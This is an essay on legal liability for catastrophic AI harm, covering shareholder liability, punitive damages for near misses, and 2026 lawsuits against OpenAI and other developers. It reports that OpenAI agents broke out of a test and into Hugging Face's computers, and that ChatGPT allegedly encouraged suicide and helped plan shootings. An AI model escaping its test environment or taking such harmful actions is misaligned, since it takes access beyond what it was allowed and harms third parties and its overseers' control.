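Suppose a model causes $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its offer price, counting staff options and stock units. Even if victims could collect the company's entire value, $8.5 trillion would remain unpaid. They would probably collect much less, because most of the $1.5 trillion reflects profits investors expect in the future, and few customers would stay after such a disaster.

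Limited liability can also make the company less careful. A precaution that cut the chance of this accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would save the public $50 billion on average, but it would save shareholders only $7.5 billion because they can't lose more than $1.5 trillion. If the precaution cost $20 billion, shareholders would be better off skipping it.

In "Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts" (1991), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman propose that shareholders pay the damages that their company can't, each in proportion to their stake. They point out that a bank can charge a higher interest rate to a company that may not be able to repay it, but a stranger whom the company injures never had a chance to bargain. California had a proportional rule of this kind for company debts until 1931. Such a rule is less drastic than making each shareholder liable for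 the whole debt, since nobody owes more because other shareholders can't pay.

In the example, the unpaid damage is about 5.67 times the company's value, so each shareholder would owe $5.67 for every dollar of stock, on top of losing the stock.

| Shareholder | Stake | Share of the unpaid $8.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Index-fund saver | $500 | About $2,800 |
| Buyer of new shares | $8,300 | About $47,000 |
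| Capabilities researcher | $44 million | About $249 million |
| Co-founder | $20 billion | About $113 billion |

The researcher almost certainly couldn't pay $249 million, because most of her wealth was in the shares that have just collapsed. If the average employee owes as much, staff would owe about $1.3 trillion in total, and victims would receive little of it. Diversified funds and large companies such as Google could pay more. In practice, the fund would owe the saver's part, and the saver would lose about $3,300 of her $50,000 savings, including her stake.

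The researcher might also avoid the debt altogether. IBTimes Australia reports that at the end of September, staff had about $73 billion of gains on vested options they had not yet used to buy shares. Unless the law counted options as shares, she could wait to buy until she knew that no claim was coming. Joseph Grundfest objected more broadly in 1992 that investors would move risky shares to people and countries that American courts can't easily reach.

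Shareholders could also avoid liability by selling their shares in time. To make this harder, Hansmann and Kraakman would normally hold liable whoever owned the shares when managers first realised that claims were very likely, even if the victims sued later. But an engineer who builds a dangerous model in 2026 and sells her shares in 2027 would still owe nothing for an accident in 2030 that nobody foresaw, and the person who bought them would pay instead.

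The proposal therefore makes people liable because of what they own, regardless of what they did. The saver would owe money, while an engineer with no shares would owe nothing as a shareholder, even if she had removed the safety test. This is a serious fault in a theory of blame but less serious in a rule for paying victims, who need the money whether or not the shareholders deserve to lose it. The rule's main advantage is that shareholders would have much more reason to want the $20 billion precaution before an accident, because they could lose everything they own.

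### Damages for near misses

Some harms are too large for any company or its shareholders to pay for, and insurers can't cover them either. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, addresses this problem in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024). He would make developers of the most dangerous systems liable without proof of negligence and require them to carry insurance. He would also let courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The extra damages would charge the company for the uninsurable risk it took, while there is still a court to charge it. A simplified version of his method is:

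*Extra damages = expected uninsurable harm ÷ chance of a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit*

Suppose releasing a model adds one in a million to the chance of extinction. That comes to 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion in expected harm. If there is also a 10 percent chance of a smaller accident that reveals the same fault, the court would award $800 billion after that accident. The company's expected payment would then be $80 billion, equal to the expected harm. If the added risk were one in 100,000, the award would be $8 trillion, far more than Anthropic is worth, so limited liability would again be a problem for Weil's method.

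OpenAI supplied an example of the kind of accident Weil has in mind. In July 2026, hundreds of its agents broke out of a test and into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the company called the incident a "warning shot". Ordinary damages would cover what Hugging Face lost, while the damages Weil proposes would also cover the danger to everyone else if the same failure in a more capable system could have killed people.

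Judges may resist Weil's method because a jury would have to estimate the chance of extinction, and experts' estimates differ by factors of thousands. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the actual loss, so legislatures would probably have to authorise damages as large as Weil proposes. His method also works only if a smaller accident happens before a catastrophic one.

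### Lawsuits against the companies and their leaders

No court has yet ordered anyone to pay for creating a risk of AI catastrophe, but several plaintiffs have asked courts to stop companies from creating one. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) asks the court to hold Altman "personally liable" and alleges that he "personally and directly benefited" from decisions that harmed users. It also alleges that he pushed out a version of ChatGPT without enough safety review, and released the product despite knowing that AI might cause human extinction. Most of the alleged harms are smaller in scale, such as encouraging suicide and helping people plan shootings. The state seeks damages, disgorgement and a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

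The case against Altman doesn't depend on his profits. Limited liability protects people only as shareholders, so executives and engineers can be liable for wrongful acts they commit or direct. Victims seldom sue an engineer, because her employer is usually liable too and has more money.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, but a judge sent it back to the Florida courts in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Altman has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no power over him (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). If he wins that argument, the claim against the company can continue without him.

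On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports the state's argument that it need only show that it will probably win, not that waiting would cause irreparable harm. The state also quoted Altman's statement to the UN Security Council that companies "must not accept too much technological risk". OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models and wanted rules for the entire industry. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. By then eight more states had sued OpenAI, seeking penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models share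 human values.

The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after discussing his plans with ChatGPT, also sued OpenAI and Altman. The case was still ongoing in December 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Damning Year Of Legal Battles Exposes Cost Of Moving Fast* (2025). Because the case concerns a death that has already happened, a court can decide it without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

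Four advocacy groups (Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI) filed the broadest suit on 12 November 2026, a week before Anthropic's listing. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. They want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and claim that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

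The groups did not sue any executives, employees or investors. California's law lets private plaintiffs obtain an injunction or recover their own money, but not damages or a company's profits, so shareholders would keep their past gains even if the groups won completely. The groups must also show that they themselves lost money or property, and sharing the risk of extinction with everyone else probably wouldn't be enough. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the danger, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

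Courts may decline to decide such cases. When a resident of Hawaii sued in 2025 to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI proved it safe, the company replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. Investors have faced fewer claims. Plaintiffs in a proposed 2023 class action accused OpenAI of disregarding catastrophic risk and also sued Microsoft, which had invested billions in it, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reported. They sought a freeze and a compensation fund. Microsoft also worked with OpenAI, so suing it is very different from suing someone who merely owns shares.

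### When nobody is left to repay

None of the rules for compensation works for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. The threat of having to pay would not deter anyone beforehand either, because a shareholder who would lose everything in a $10 trillion accident has no more money to lose if everybody dies. She would also lose her life, but she was already taking that risk.

Anything owed for that risk must therefore be paid before the harm occurs. Enterprise liability would have to be a charge on dangerous training or a compulsory safety fund, and disgorged profits would have to fund prevention while it is still possible. When people give then matters as much as how much they give, because a pledge that pays out after a catastrophe is worth nothing. KSL reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

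Dario Amodei wrote in September that another year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well, according to the journalist Andrew Moran. If he is right, the founders could do more for the people they endanger by slowing down their own company and persuading rivals to do the same than by giving away $112 billion afterwards. The capabilities researcher can't make that decision for the company, but she can stop doing her own part of the work.
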